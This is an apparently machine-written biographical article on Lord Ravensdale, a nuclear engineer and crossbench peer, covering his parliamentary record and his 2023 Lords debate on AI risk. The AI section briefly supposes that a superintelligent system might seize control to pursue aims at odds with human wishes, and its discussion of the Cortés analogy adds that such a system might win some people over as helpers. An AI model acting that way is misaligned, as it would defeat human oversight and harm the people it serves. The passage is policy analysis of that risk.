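# Daniel Mosley, Lord Ravensdale: engineer and crossbench peer

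## Who is Lord Ravensdale, and how did an engineer come to sit in the House of Lords?

Daniel Mosley, 4th Baron Ravensdale (born 10 October 1982), is a British nuclear engineer and a member of the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament. He belongs to no party. He entered the House in April 2019 as a hereditary peer, lost his seat in April 2026 when Parliament ended hereditary peers' right to sit there, and returned about six weeks later as a life peer. He has continued to work as an engineer while serving in the House, and much of what he says there concerns energy and infrastructure. Readers who follow AI policy are more likely to know him for opening a Lords debate on 24 July 2023 about advanced AI and its risks.

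### How the House works

The Lords examines and amends bills and can delay most of them, but the elected House of Commons prevails on most legislation. Most members of the Lords are life peers. The monarch appoints them on the prime minister's advice, and their children do not inherit their titles.

A hereditary peer holds an inherited title. Such a title used to bring a seat in the House of Lords, until the House of Lords Act 1999 removed most hereditary peers and let up to 92 stay. The Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns for an elected second chamber, puts the number who lost their seats at 667. Two of the 92 who stayed sat because they held ceremonial offices. When any of the others died or left, a by-election filled the seat, according to the House of Lords Library's briefing on the end of the system. In most by-elections, only hereditary peers in the same party group voted, so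 Conservatives chose a Conservative's successor. For fifteen seats, the whole House voted.

A bill in the Lords gets a formal first reading and then a second reading, where members debate its principles. In committee they work through the text and propose changes, called amendments. They can propose more at the report stage, and third reading is mostly for tidying up. If the Commons and the Lords still disagree, the bill goes back and forth between them until one side gives way, which members call ping-pong. Members often propose an amendment in committee, hear what the minister offers, and propose it again at the report stage if the offer falls short. Ravensdale did this in February 2026 with a bill on aviation fuel, telling the House he had "simply retabled" his committee amendment. The speech appears in *Lord Ravensdale*, Westminster Brief's online archive of his contributions.

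When the House cannot settle a point by voice, it holds a division, in which members vote Content or Not Content and Parliament publishes their names. Party members vote under a whip, an instruction from their party. Crossbenchers, who belong to no party, have no whip, and they do split. In a division of 24 March 2025 on a National Insurance bill, 26 crossbenchers, including Ravensdale, voted for and 14 against, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lord Ravensdale Alert Sample*. In a speech reproduced by Westminster Brief, the Earl of Devon, another hereditary crossbencher, told the House that the group does "not speak with a single voice" and has no political machinery to lobby with. A crossbencher who wants to change a bill therefore has to find supporters one at a time, from any side.

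### The engineering career

Ravensdale studied aerospace engineering at the University of Sheffield. His entry in the reference book *Who's Who* lists a first-class honours degree, while *Lord Ravensdale*, an undated profile on a political news site, calls it a master's. Both can be right, because British universities offer a four-year engineering degree, the MEng, which is called a master's but is awarded with an honours class, like a bachelor's degree.

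In 2006 he joined Atkins, a large engineering consultancy that now trades as AtkinsRéalis, as a systems engineer. Systems engineers work on how the parts of a plant or machine fit together and behave as a whole. According to *Who's Who*, he became a project manager in 2011 and a project director in 2015. He was still a project director when he stood for the Lords in 2019.

Some biographical pages still use that title, but it is out of date. Members of the Lords have to declare relevant paid work when they speak, and the speeches in Westminster Brief show Ravensdale declaring himself a chief engineer at AtkinsRéalis in July 2025 and repeatedly up to March 2026. The government used the same title in May 2026. Broadly, a project director is responsible for delivering a job on time and on budget, and a chief engineer for whether the engineering is right. This suggests he has moved back towards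 technical work, though the declarations give only his title, not his duties.

He is also a chartered engineer, registered through the Institution of Mechanical Engineers. Anyone in Britain may call themselves an engineer, but a professional body grants the chartered title only after assessing a person's education and experience.

He specialises in nuclear safety and the systems design of pressurised water reactors, according to *The Lord Ravensdale*, a profile by the city's promotional body, Marketing Nottingham. A pressurised water reactor pumps water through its hot core at a pressure too high for the water to boil. The heat then passes through the walls of thousands of thin tubes to a second circuit, where water boils and the steam drives a turbine. Systems design covers the pumps, valves, cooling circuits and controls around the core. Nuclear safety means showing in advance that the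 plant will shut down, stay cool and contain its radioactive material even when equipment fails or operators make mistakes. Much of this work concerns accidents that are not expected to happen during the plant's lifetime.

The Nottingham profile credits him with 14 years in the nuclear sector. It is undated, but it lists a committee seat he held around 2025, so he would have started nuclear work in about 2011. The government's *Citations for peerages May 26* (2026) gives 20 years in "the nuclear and defence industries", which matches his arrival at Atkins in 2006. He may have spent his first few years mainly on defence, which would explain the difference. This is an inference, though his 2019 election statement does mention defence programmes and procurement.

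### The by-election of March 2019

He inherited the barony in February 2017 from his grandfather, the novelist Nicholas Mosley. Coverage of the election two years later dwelt on his relation to his great-grandfather, Sir Oswald Mosley, who founded the British Union of Fascists. The title gave him the right to join the register of hereditary peers kept by the Clerk of the Parliaments, but not a seat in the Lords. Only people on the register could stand for election. The House of Lords' *Crossbench hereditary peers' by-election* (2023) sets out the rules for a later contest of the same kind. He stood in 2018 and lost.

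The next chance came when Viscount Slim, a crossbencher, died on 12 January 2019. UK Parliament's *Previous by-elections in the House of Lords* dates the poll to 26 March, and the House heard the result the next day. The 31 hereditary peers who already sat in the Crossbench group could vote, and fourteen candidates stood.

In an election statement of a few lines, Ravensdale described himself as a chartered engineer with experience of international defence and nuclear energy programmes, who now managed teams on reactor engineering projects for "a major nuclear client". He also listed digital transformation among his skills. He wrote, "A political independent, I would champion the Midlands and commit to regular attendance". He said that he would continue his consultancy work, which would benefit the House by keeping his knowledge of engineering and industry current. Members of the Lords mostly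 draw a daily allowance and no salary, so a second occupation is normal there, but it was less usual for a candidate to be in his thirties and still busy with his career.

The voters ranked the candidates in order of preference. Under this system, the alternative vote, a candidate who has at least half of the first preferences wins at once. Otherwise the count eliminates the weakest candidates and passes their votes to the next name on each ballot paper, until somebody gets there. On this occasion it took one round. The official result, in the House of Lords' *Crossbench hereditary peers' by-election, March 2019* (2019), gives these first preferences:

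| Candidate | First preferences |
|---|---|
| Lord Ravensdale | 18 |
| Lord Meston | 4 |
| Six others | 1 each |
| Six others | 0 |

With 28 valid votes, a candidate needed 14. Turnout was 90%, and nearly two-thirds of those who voted put Lord Ravensdale first. Nobody published reasons, so any account of why he won is guesswork, but crossbenchers value professional expertise, and his statement emphasised his work as a nuclear engineer. Among the losing candidates, Lord Meston returned to the House through a later by-election, and Lord Hampton, who had received no votes, joined in 2022.

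Ravensdale's membership began on 3 April 2019, according to UK Parliament's *Lord Ravensdale*. At 36 he was the youngest member of the House.

### The dispute over the seat

Many people objected to the by-election that brought him into the Lords, but few objected to him. Parallel Parliament's *Hereditary Peers By-election Debate* (2019) records that when the clerk announced the result, the Labour peer Lord Grocott said he was not criticising the winner. He then pointed out that all 14 candidates were men, that there were two electors for each candidate, and that the by-election, the 37th of its kind, had cost £600, or about £21 a vote.

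Grocott had a bill before the House to abolish these by-elections, and it had enough support. UK Parliament's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) (Abolition of By-Elections) Bill* (2019) records that on 15 March, less than two weeks before the result, members voted 87 to 23 to end one stretch of debate on the bill and come to a decision. But a handful of opponents had put down dozens of amendments, and time ran out. Grocott said Ravensdale's by-election would have been the last if the bill had passed.

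The day after the result, the Electoral Reform Society (2019) called it "a mockery of democracy". Its chief executive, Hughes (2019), argued in *While MPs debate our democratic future, another aristocrat takes a seat* that 18 votes were no mandate for a lawmaker, when the average Commons by-election drew 28,823 votes, about a thousand times the 28 cast in this one. The society also objected that the new member, at 36, might sit for half a century without voters being able to remove him, drawing a tax-free allowance of £305 for each day he attended.

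That description of the system is hard to fault, but the comparison with the Commons is a little weaker than it seems, because life peers sit in the same chamber with the same powers and nobody votes for them. The hereditary seats differed in who could apply. Anybody can in principle be given a life peerage, while hereditary by-elections were open only to people on a register of titles, nearly all of which pass down the male line. The society would replace appointed members too, so its position is consistent, but most of its complaints about Ravensdale (no public vote, no way to remove him, a seat for life) apply equally to several hundred of his colleagues.

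Six years later, when the government's bill to remove the hereditary peers was well advanced, another peer defended the hereditary system. Ravensdale had spoken in the Lords' second reading debate on the Planning and Infrastructure Bill on 25 June 2025, and the next speaker said he had shown how the system brings in "a comparatively youthful expertise of a non-partisan nature" (Westminster Brief). Earlier in the same sitting, Viscount Hanworth, a Labour hereditary peer, had complained that the department in charge of energy policy employed few scientists or engineers, and that the officials responsible for nuclear policy held degrees in subjects such as archaeology and history (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Hanworth was not talking about Ravensdale, but his complaint helps to explain why a reactor engineer might seem worth keeping in the Lords.

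The reformers objected to the method of selection, while the defender praised one peer chosen by it. One good result is weak evidence for a method, and only people who had inherited a title were eligible. Still, the defender had a point about age and occupation. Appointed peers tend to arrive after a career has made them prominent, and it is not obvious that anyone would have chosen a 36-year-old project director for a life peerage in 2019.

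### Losing the seat and getting it back

Keir Starmer's Labour government introduced the House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill in September 2024 to carry out a manifesto promise. By-elections had already stopped while the House considered the question. The Lords amended the bill so that the hereditary peers then sitting could stay until they died or chose to leave, but the government rejected the amendment. Westminster Brief's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill* reports that the government argued at the final stage that the change would have kept hereditary peers in the House "for decades to come".

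Baroness Smith of Basildon, the leader of the House, settled the dispute by offering the Conservative opposition and the crossbenchers an agreed number of life peerages each. She accepted that both groups relied on the experience of some hereditary members. The bill cleared the Lords on 10 March 2026 and received royal assent on 18 March. It took effect when the parliamentary session closed on 29 April, ending Ravensdale's membership after seven years and one month.

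On 12 May the government published *Political Peerages May 2026* (2026), a list of 26 hereditary peers who were to receive life peerages. Nine were crossbenchers, including Daniel Mosley, Lord Ravensdale. The Earl of Kinnoull had received a life peerage in December, so ten of the 31 hereditary crossbenchers who had been sitting in March would have life peerages, according to the House of Lords Library's table. Ravensdale's official citation focuses on his committee work and his amendments to legislation, and mentions his engineering post last.

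A new member normally enters the chamber in robes, between two supporters, while a clerk reads out the document that creates the peerage. The House considered a motion of 22 April that required returning hereditary peers only to take the oath and sign an undertaking to follow the code of conduct, according to Westminster Brief's *Introductions* (2026). About two a day returned through the first half of June. Brooke (2026), in *Hereditary Peers given Life Peerages, 2026*, a running log on a forum about titles, noted Ravensdale's name on the Lords website on 12 June, the date of his life peerage.

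His new title is Lord Ravensdale of Little Eaton, after a village in Derbyshire, but hardly anyone will use it. Under the standing orders of the House, members go by their senior title, and his inherited barony outranks the new one, so he remains Lord Ravensdale in the record. His heir will receive the inherited barony but not his seat.

The appointment means that he could again sit for decades, as the Electoral Reform Society forecast, and this time without even the 18 votes he received for his hereditary seat. It also somewhat weakens the claim that the hereditary system was what brought his expertise into the House, since the government has now appointed him in the ordinary way. But it did so on the strength of the record he built in his hereditary seat.

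## What has he worked on in Parliament?

Ravensdale proposes amendments to other people's bills, mainly the government's. Most of these bills concern energy, planning or infrastructure. By the end of 2025 he had not introduced a bill of his own. Parallel Parliament's *Bill Debates* counts about 44,000 words from him on fourteen bills. More than half were on three of them: the Energy Act 2023 (9,043 words), the Planning and Infrastructure Bill (8,164) and the Levelling-up and Regeneration Act 2023 (5,858).

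Ravensdale has no party behind him, so he starts by collecting signatures for his amendment. Up to three colleagues can add their names, and his supporters usually come from more than one party, which makes it harder for a front bench to dismiss the proposal as an opponent's. He then meets the minister, sometimes several times over a period of months. At the end of the debate he either withdraws the amendment, usually in return for some assurance, or asks to "test the opinion of the House", which means calling a vote. Ministers would rather not lose a vote, because they then have to find time and votes in the Commons to reverse it.

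### The climate amendment of 2023

The Levelling-up and Regeneration Bill was a large bill about regional inequality and, above all, planning. It created national development management policies, which the housing secretary writes for planning decisions in England. These policies override a local plan where the two conflict.

Ravensdale wanted climate change to count for more in planning. Existing law required councils to draw up local plans that help to limit climate change and adapt to it, but this duty did not apply to decisions on individual planning applications. In those decisions, climate was one consideration among many, and the decision-maker chose how much weight to give it. In Parallel Parliament's *All 8 Lord Ravensdale contributions to the Levelling-up and Regeneration Act 2023*, he gave the example of a solar farm in Derbyshire that would have supplied about 13,000 homes. A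 planning inspector refused it in December 2022 because it would harm the landscape.

His first attempt, Amendment 179, came up in committee in March 2023. It would have given planning a purpose in law and required planning authorities to have "special regard" to the national climate and environmental targets. Two crossbenchers and a Labour peer had signed it. The minister replied that national policy already set out clear purposes for planning, and Ravensdale withdrew the amendment.

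Over the next five months he rewrote it in response to the government's objections. The new version, Amendment 191, dropped the statement of purpose and kept the duty. This time Baroness Hayman of Ullock (Labour), Lord Teverson (Liberal Democrat) and Lord Lansley (Conservative) co-signed it. He modelled the duty on a 1990 Act under which planners must have "special regard" to preserving listed buildings. The phrase means that planners must give the matter considerable weight, though other considerations can still outweigh it. Cornerstone Barristers, in *"Special regard" to Net Zero in planning decisions*, compared the legal weight that climate targets would have gained with the weight that protected heritage already has.

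At the report stage on 4 September, the minister argued that local plans would bring climate policy into planning decisions. Ravensdale replied that many councils had no plan, or a very old one, and called a vote, which he won by 182 to 172. Hargreaves (2023) reported the result in *Victory for the Ravensdale's climate amendment to the Levelling Up and Regeneration Bill*, a press release from UK100, a local government network that had lobbied peers to support him.

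MPs rejected the amendment, by then numbered Amendment 45. On 23 October he moved that the Lords insist on it, and defeated the government by 189 votes to 186. UK Parliament's *Levelling-up and Regeneration Bill* (2023), the record of the division, lists 97 Labour members, 57 Liberal Democrats and 26 crossbenchers on his side. Those 180 votes would not have been enough without nine others, four of them from Democratic Unionists. No Conservative voted for the motion, and Lord Lansley, who had signed the amendment in September, voted against it. Signatures from several parties had helped to make the proposal respectable, but he won the division with opposition and crossbench votes.

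The next day MPs rejected Amendment 45 again and offered a weaker replacement. According to Hansard's *Commons Reason and Amendment* (2023), Earl Howe, the minister, objected that the original would require councils to show that each plan and decision gave special regard to climate change and fitted the national carbon targets, and that opponents of a decision would probably challenge it in court on those grounds. Ravensdale accepted the replacement on 25 October, calling it "great progress". He said he still wanted a statutory duty and asked for the climate targets to appear in the bill's explanatory notes, which Howe agreed to consider. The Earl of Lytton, a fellow crossbencher, judged the result more than a token gain, though not everything supporters wanted.

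The table shows how the two texts differ. The left-hand column follows the text of Amendment 45 in the UK Parliament's paper on the exchange between the Houses, and the right-hand column follows the *Levelling-up and Regeneration Act 2023*.

| | Amendment 45 | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The Secretary of State and planning authorities | The Secretary of State |
| What it covers | National planning policy and advice, and decisions on planning applications | National development management policies |
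| Strength | "Special regard" | "Regard" |
| Link to climate targets | Written into the definitions | None |

The Midlands Engine, a regional development partnership, credited Ravensdale with the initial amendment and said the change would make climate a compulsory part of local planning decisions. That depended on ministers writing the new national policies.

### The second attempt

He proposed the stronger duty again as an amendment to the Planning and Infrastructure Bill, first in committee on 9 September 2025 (Amendment 127) and then at the report stage on 29 October (Amendment 114). By then the government had added more about climate change to the National Planning Policy Framework, its main guidance to planners. Ravensdale welcomed that but thought it insufficient. In the September debate, reproduced by Westminster Brief, he argued that guidance is not "future-proofed" and does not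 refer to the national targets. He also blamed building delays on the lack of clear priorities, citing Salt Cross, an Oxfordshire development that legal challenges had held up for years.

By now Labour was in government. Labour peers had supplied half of his votes in 2023, and one of them, Baroness Taylor of Stevenage, had since begun speaking for the housing ministry in the Lords. But the party now made the same objection as the Conservatives had. According to Westminster Brief's *Planning and Infrastructure Bill* (2025), the minister replied in October that existing law and policy covered much of what he proposed, and that a duty about something as broad as climate change could expose many decisions to challenge.

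Ravensdale responded to concerns about litigation by pointing out that courts have interpreted "special regard" in listed building cases for decades. He added that about eight other bodies or sectors, including Ofgem, NHS trusts and pension trustees, had acquired climate or nature duties without, as far as he knew, any resulting court cases. Both points support his case but don't settle the question. It is usually clear whether a development affects a listed building, whereas nearly every development affects emissions. Planning authorities also make far more individual decisions than a regulator like Ofgem, and many of those decisions give a neighbour or developer a reason to sue. A clearer rule might reduce disputes in the long run, as he argued, but probably not in the first few years.

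He withdrew the amendment after the minister promised a consultation on clearer national policies and further meetings about wording he had proposed. Seven weeks later the government launched the consultation and dropped the mechanism on which his 2023 success depended. *Chief Planner Newsletter December 2025* (2025), from the housing ministry (MHCLG), announced that national policies for planning decisions would not, for now, have a statutory basis. The housing minister's written statement, on UK Parliament's website, gave the reason as "not insignificant risk and uncertainty". The matter was still under review in August 2026, according to MHCLG's *Government response to the proposed reforms to the National Planning Policy Framework* (2026). The climate clause has been in force since 31 January 2024, but it applies only when ministers prepare or modify a kind of policy that they have decided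 not to introduce for now. The revised guidance does contain policies on climate change for individual planning decisions, which are closer in substance to what he wanted but lack the legal weight.

He has had less success with embodied carbon, the emissions from making, moving and assembling building materials. He put these at 50 million tonnes a year in the UK, more than aviation and shipping combined, and no regulation limited them. His 2023 amendment would have made developers of larger buildings report their embodied carbon, with limits to follow once enough data existed. In committee he exempted small schemes to spare small builders the cost. He asked about the issue again in October 2024 and heard that research was nearly complete. In August 2026 MHCLG declined to make embodied carbon assessments compulsory through planning, because of the burden and the effect on schemes' financial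 viability.

### ARIA, energy and aviation fuel

In late 2021 the Lords debated the bill to create the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research with unusual freedom from ministers. ARIA is modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency. Ravensdale praised DARPA's freedom to fail, and gave as an example its early project for a crewed spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions. But he thought the government had copied only part of the model. DARPA also had a clear purpose, national security, and the Department of Defense as a customer for its inventions. ARIA would have no stated aim, and its £800 million would be a small sum by the standards of national research spending.

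Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* records his Amendment 1, which directed the agency to pursue "a sustainable and resilient society, planet and economy". Lord Lansley replied that the word "sustainable" could be stretched to cover almost anything, so the agency's leaders would not know what it ruled out. He preferred to let them choose their own missions, which, unlike an Act, could change over time. Ravensdale quoted DARPA's deputy director, who had told MPs that national security "frames everything" DARPA does.

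I think Lansley had the better of this exchange.

National security could give DARPA's work a focus because it was a specific purpose and came with a customer. Ravensdale had kept his amendment broad because ministers did not want to constrain ARIA, but a purpose that broad could do little to focus its research. He withdrew the amendment and returned at the report stage on 14 December with a narrower one, also on Parallel Parliament, requiring ARIA to give "due consideration" to net zero and other environmental goals. The Act that passed in 2022 contains no such duty. In 2023 he returned to the DARPA model and proposed an AI version of ARIA.

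He again wanted a statement of purpose in the Energy Bill. His Amendment 1, at the report stage in March 2023, listed reliability, climate commitments, fair prices and efficiency, and required an annual report to Parliament, according to another member's summary on Parallel Parliament. The Act has no such general purpose clause, but it does create an independent operator to plan the energy system as a whole and advise the government. He called this the most important part of the bill (Parallel Parliament, *Energy Bill*, 2023).

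He also asked for nuclear energy to qualify for the renewable transport fuel obligation, which requires fuel suppliers to provide a share of low-carbon fuel and rewards its producers. A reactor can supply electricity or heat to make hydrogen, which can be a fuel or an ingredient in one. Parallel Parliament's *All 6 Lord Ravensdale contributions to the Energy Act 2023* includes his argument for treating nuclear the same as other low-carbon sources, and his suggestion that building Sizewell C, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, could help start a British hydrogen industry. The Act as passed allows nuclear-derived fuel to count towards the obligation.

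A local biography credits him with successful amendments to two Acts. The claim is fair for the Levelling-up Act if "successful" means that he caused a change, although ministers wrote the clause that became law. The second is most likely the Energy Act, which has a provision on nuclear-derived fuel, but the Act's text does not show who persuaded the government to include it.

The Sustainable Aviation Fuel Bill set up a scheme to guarantee producers' revenue, so that investors would pay for new plants. He spoke on it nine times on 10 December 2025. One worry was that the money would go to HEFA, jet fuel made from used cooking oil and other fats, which companies already sell. Less mature methods include power-to-liquid, which combines captured carbon dioxide with hydrogen made using low-carbon electricity. Nuclear reactors could provide that electricity, which is presumably why he declared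 his role in a pro-nuclear group during the debate.

He brought his committee amendment back on 10 February 2026, and the minister said the government intended to exclude HEFA from the scheme. Ravensdale said this was "further than the Government have gone before", according to Parallel Parliament. A minister's statement is weaker than a clause in the Act because a later government can change its mind, but it gives investors an indication of what to expect. In one division on the bill that day, he and five other crossbenchers voted for a change that 24 crossbenchers opposed. It failed by 186 votes to 251.

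### Questions, offices and interests

Members can also put written questions to ministers, who have to publish an answer. Several of his 2025 questions, collected by Parallel Parliament, concern the nuclear industry. In February he asked why a new "skills passport" for energy workers left out nuclear construction, when the sector needed 40,000 more people by 2030. The government replied that industry led the scheme and that officials were discussing how to expand it. That month he also asked about making nuclear projects eligible for green finance. The government said only that a consultation had closed on 6 February and that it was reviewing the responses. In June he asked about a legal ban on Russian nuclear fuel by 2028. The government restated a commitment to remove it from UK supply by 2030 but did not offer legislation.

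His regional work mostly concerns the Midlands. He has pressed for the Midlands Rail Hub, a programme of rail improvements. He has also pressed for lower business rates, the tax on commercial property, after counting 14 empty shops along 200 metres of central Derby. In early 2026 he worked with the Social Mobility Commission, a public body, on amendments to the English Devolution and Community Empowerment Bill.

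He sat on the Lords Environment and Climate Change Committee from 31 January 2024 to 30 January 2025. According to UK Parliament, he was vice-chair of the board of the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which briefs both Houses on research, from 23 October 2024 to 29 April 2026. His other roles are unofficial. He had declared a directorship of Peers for the Planet, a cross-party climate group, by November 2021 and still declared it in March 2026. He spoke as co-chair of Legislators for Nuclear, a group of parliamentarians who support nuclear power, in July, September and December 2025.

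Westminster Brief shows that he declares his AtkinsRéalis post when dealing with nuclear matters. The Lords' code of conduct requires members to list their outside interests in a public register and to declare in debate any that a reasonable person might think had influenced them. Members may speak and vote on the industry that employs them, but they may not take payment for parliamentary services or seek a benefit exclusively for their employer.

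His employer does nuclear engineering, so it stands to gain when the government supports more reactors, and declaring that interest does not remove it. In his favour, the measures he has proposed would help the whole industry, and he has spent much of his effort on planning duties and carbon reporting that have little to do with reactors. He also draws some of his evidence from his job. When he told the House in September 2023 that companies were ready to measure embodied carbon, he cited an infrastructure bid he was working on at the time.

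## What did he say about AI risk in the 2023 debate, and how well do his arguments hold?

On 24 July 2023 Ravensdale opened a Lords debate on advanced AI, its risks, and how Britain and other countries might regulate it. He used a take-note motion, which lets members discuss a subject without deciding anything. The debate ran for nearly three hours, and Hansard (2023), the official report, records speeches from 28 members, 15 of them crossbenchers.

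### How the debate came about

He began by saying that this was "not just my debate". Several crossbenchers had put the subject forward, including Baroness Kidron, Lord Patel and Lord Harries, a former Bishop of Oxford.

Ravensdale gave two reasons for wanting it. The first was the progress of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. He thought some of them could probably pass the Turing test, which a machine passes if people conversing with it in writing cannot tell it from a human. Their progress had also revived the question of existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently wreck its prospects.

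His second reason was timing. The government had set out its plans in March in a White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), and he thought events had already overtaken parts of it. The House of Lords Library's briefing for the debate (2023) described some of these events. More than 1,000 AI experts and backers had called for a six-month pause in building the largest systems. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had announced a global summit on AI safety, and journalists had noticed ministers talking less about benefits and more about risks. If the government was rethinking its approach, this was a good time for the Lords to try to influence it.

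He also drew on *A New National Purpose*, a report published six weeks earlier by a former Labour prime minister and a former Conservative leader (Blair and Hague, 2023). It called for a national AI laboratory and far more public computing power. Ravensdale credited them with the laboratory, but his description of AI as "the most important technology of our generation" is also theirs, word for word, and much of the policy half of his speech follows their report closely. He added the reactor project, the climate economics and the Aztecs himself.

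### The reactor records

Ravensdale started with the benefits of AI and described a job he had worked on several years before. His team had to move the complete design records of a nuclear reactor, hundreds of thousands of documents, from an old computer system to a new one. Somebody proposed having eight graduate engineers transfer the data by hand, which he thought "a terrible waste of talent".

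Instead, some of the firm's young engineers wrote a program that used the two systems through their ordinary screens, as a person would. It finished within months. He put the saving at hundreds of thousands of pounds and thousands of hours of engineers' time.

This was automation more than what people usually meant by AI in 2023, since nothing in his account suggests that the program learned. He presented it as an early step, and said that industry was now adding machine learning so that software could use past experience to resolve discrepancies in the data. He connected this with Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, where dividing the work into small steps raises output but makes each job tedious. He argued that AI would take over the tedious part and make people happier.

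That is plausible for graduate engineers, who had better work to move on to. But later in the debate Baroness Primarolo, a Labour peer, described Amazon staff in Coventry, on £10.50 an hour, whose employer used technology to hold them to targets they could not know. Employers usually decide whether software removes drudgery or enforces it.

### Weitzman and the worst case

Ravensdale accepted that there had been "much hyperbole around AI risk", but said that people should take the risks seriously. His main argument, made in one sentence, was that governments should approach rapid growth in computing power and the possible arrival of superintelligence as the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman had approached climate change. Weitzman had used worst-case scenarios to justify spending large sums on climate change now. Ravensdale defined superintelligence as "something that far exceeds human intellectual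 capabilities in every area".

A cost-benefit analysis multiplies the damage from each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The worst outcomes usually contribute little because they are so unlikely. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, pointed out that this depends on how quickly the probabilities shrink as the damage grows. An analyst can safely ignore the extremes if the probabilities shrink very fast (a thin tail), but the extremes can dominate the total if they shrink slowly (a fat tail).

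The figures below are purely illustrative and describe no real risk. Each expected loss is the damage multiplied by its probability.

| Damage | Probability, thin tail | Expected loss | Probability, fat tail | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.05 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.005% | 0.005 | 0.4% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001% | 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.8 |

With the thin tail, leaving out the two worst outcomes changes the total by about 3%. With the fat tail, those two outcomes make up 80% of the total, although their combined probability is less than one in 200.

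Weitzman expected fat tails because nobody has observed the extremes, so we can't tell from the data how unlikely they are. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), he compared two standard probability curves for the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. He set both to give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 10°C was 1.4% on the fat-tailed curve and 0.00007% on the thin-tailed one, a 20,000-fold difference.

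In the strongest form of this argument, which Weitzman called the dismal theorem, the expected loss has no upper limit and ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built one of the best-known climate models, granted in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distribution. But he found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. In a later draft (Nordhaus, 2010), he explained that these conditions concern the structure of the uncertainty and how strongly society dislikes risk. Weitzman replied that he cared much more about the basic ideas than about the particular mathematics he had used to express them.

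Ravensdale needs only the basic idea that an analyst should not drop the worst cases just because they are improbable. That idea is hard to apply to AI. Weitzman could start from 22 published studies of how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and he still called his own estimates of the extremes "wildly uncertain". In 2023, AI had no comparable body of measurements, only people's opinions. Lord St John of Bletso, a crossbencher, told the House that half of leading AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction through loss of control. He had heard this on a podcast the day before, and he did not share the alarm.

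If 10% is anywhere near right, extinction from AI is not a tail risk, and Weitzman's argument isn't needed to justify spending a great deal on preventing it. If the true figure is one in a million, the case for spending that much depends on how much one values humanity's survival. Weitzman's model required the same judgement, because he had to put a value on avoiding the end of civilisation to keep the expected loss finite. His argument is a reason not to treat a poorly understood risk as zero, but it can't be used to decide which of these figures is right.

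If ignorance alone is enough, the argument also applies to every imaginable catastrophe that nobody can rule out, so there has to be a reason to single out AI. Ravensdale pointed to the speed of progress and the growth in computing power, but did not explain how a more capable system would become dangerous. Blair and Hague briefly explained that a system smarter than humans might seize control to achieve objectives that don't match what people want. Ravensdale's case would have been stronger if he had taken that explanation from them too.

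The argument works better for AI than for climate in one respect, because the possible losses are closer. Weitzman's worst cases lie about two centuries away, while Ravensdale was talking about "the coming decades". Economists usually discount distant losses. At an illustrative 3% a year, a £100 loss counts as about 27p today if it comes in 200 years, and £55 if it comes in 20.

It works less well in another respect, because Weitzman could estimate how much precautions would reduce the risk. On his fat-tailed curve, holding greenhouse gases at 500 parts per million instead of 700 cuts the chance of 10°C of warming from 3.2% to 0.83%. Nobody could produce a similar estimate for an AI law in 2023. That is a reason to fund research first, which is roughly what Ravensdale went on to propose.

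### Cortés and the Aztecs

Ravensdale said that history had no parallel for what AI might unleash, but suggested that the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs might be instructive. He told the House that the Aztecs had been there for "many thousands of years", and that each year had been much like the last until Hernán Cortés and his ships arrived in 1519. Within months, he said, a few hundred men had conquered an empire of millions. He saw regulation as the way for Britain to avoid a similar fate.

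Most of the details are wrong. People had lived in the region for thousands of years, but the Aztecs founded their capital, Tenochtitlan, only in about 1325. The alliance of three cities that ruled the empire dated from 1428, so it was about 90 years old when Cortés landed, and it had spent those years fighting and expanding. Spanish expeditions had also reached the Mexican coast before him, in 1517 and 1518.

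The conquest took more than two years. Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in November 1519 as a guest and soon took its ruler, Moctezuma, captive. The inhabitants drove the Spaniards out in the summer of 1520, inflicting heavy losses. The Spaniards returned to besiege the city in 1521, and it fell that August. By then Cortés had around 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, above all from Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had never subdued. Smallpox had meanwhile reached the city and killed a large part of the population, including Moctezuma's successor.

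So a few hundred men did not conquer the empire alone, and superior weapons were only part of the reason they won. The story still supports a narrower point, that a small group with unfamiliar abilities can bring down a much larger society that has misjudged it. Smallpox has no obvious counterpart in AI, but the alliances arguably make the story more relevant, because they show that a newcomer doesn't have to overpower everyone if it can get some of the locals to help.

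The comparison also assumes that an AI system would have aims of its own that set it against humans, as Cortés did when he came looking for gold and territory. Sceptics dispute this. People can also decide how to build AI systems, whereas the Aztecs had no say in the building of Cortés's ships. That control is a better argument for regulation than anything in the story of the conquest.

### What he proposed

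Ravensdale doubted that the government, or anyone else in the chamber, had a fully worked-out plan for regulating AI. He did not claim to have one either, but he made four proposals.

Ravensdale argued that a government cannot regulate what it does not adequately understand, so Britain needed a "sovereign research capability", meaning expertise that the state controls. He wanted a research body that would also develop regulation, modelled on ARIA, the agency for high-risk research whose founding bill he had tried to amend in 2021. Ministers could either create a separate "ARIA-AI" or give part of the existing agency more money and an AI focus. He said that putting the work inside a government department or a traditional research organisation was "simply not going to work", because such a body would lack agility and would not attract the best people.

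Blair and Hague also wanted ARIA to have more money, at least £2 billion a year, but they opposed earmarking it for AI because the point of the agency was its freedom to choose its own subjects. Their proposed laboratory, Sentinel, would be separate and would test the most advanced systems. It would not try to build more powerful ones unless safety improved as well. Ravensdale set no such limit on the body he proposed. He wanted it to start solving AI safety problems and also to give Britain a "unique competitive advantage", and he did not say which should come first if the two conflicted.

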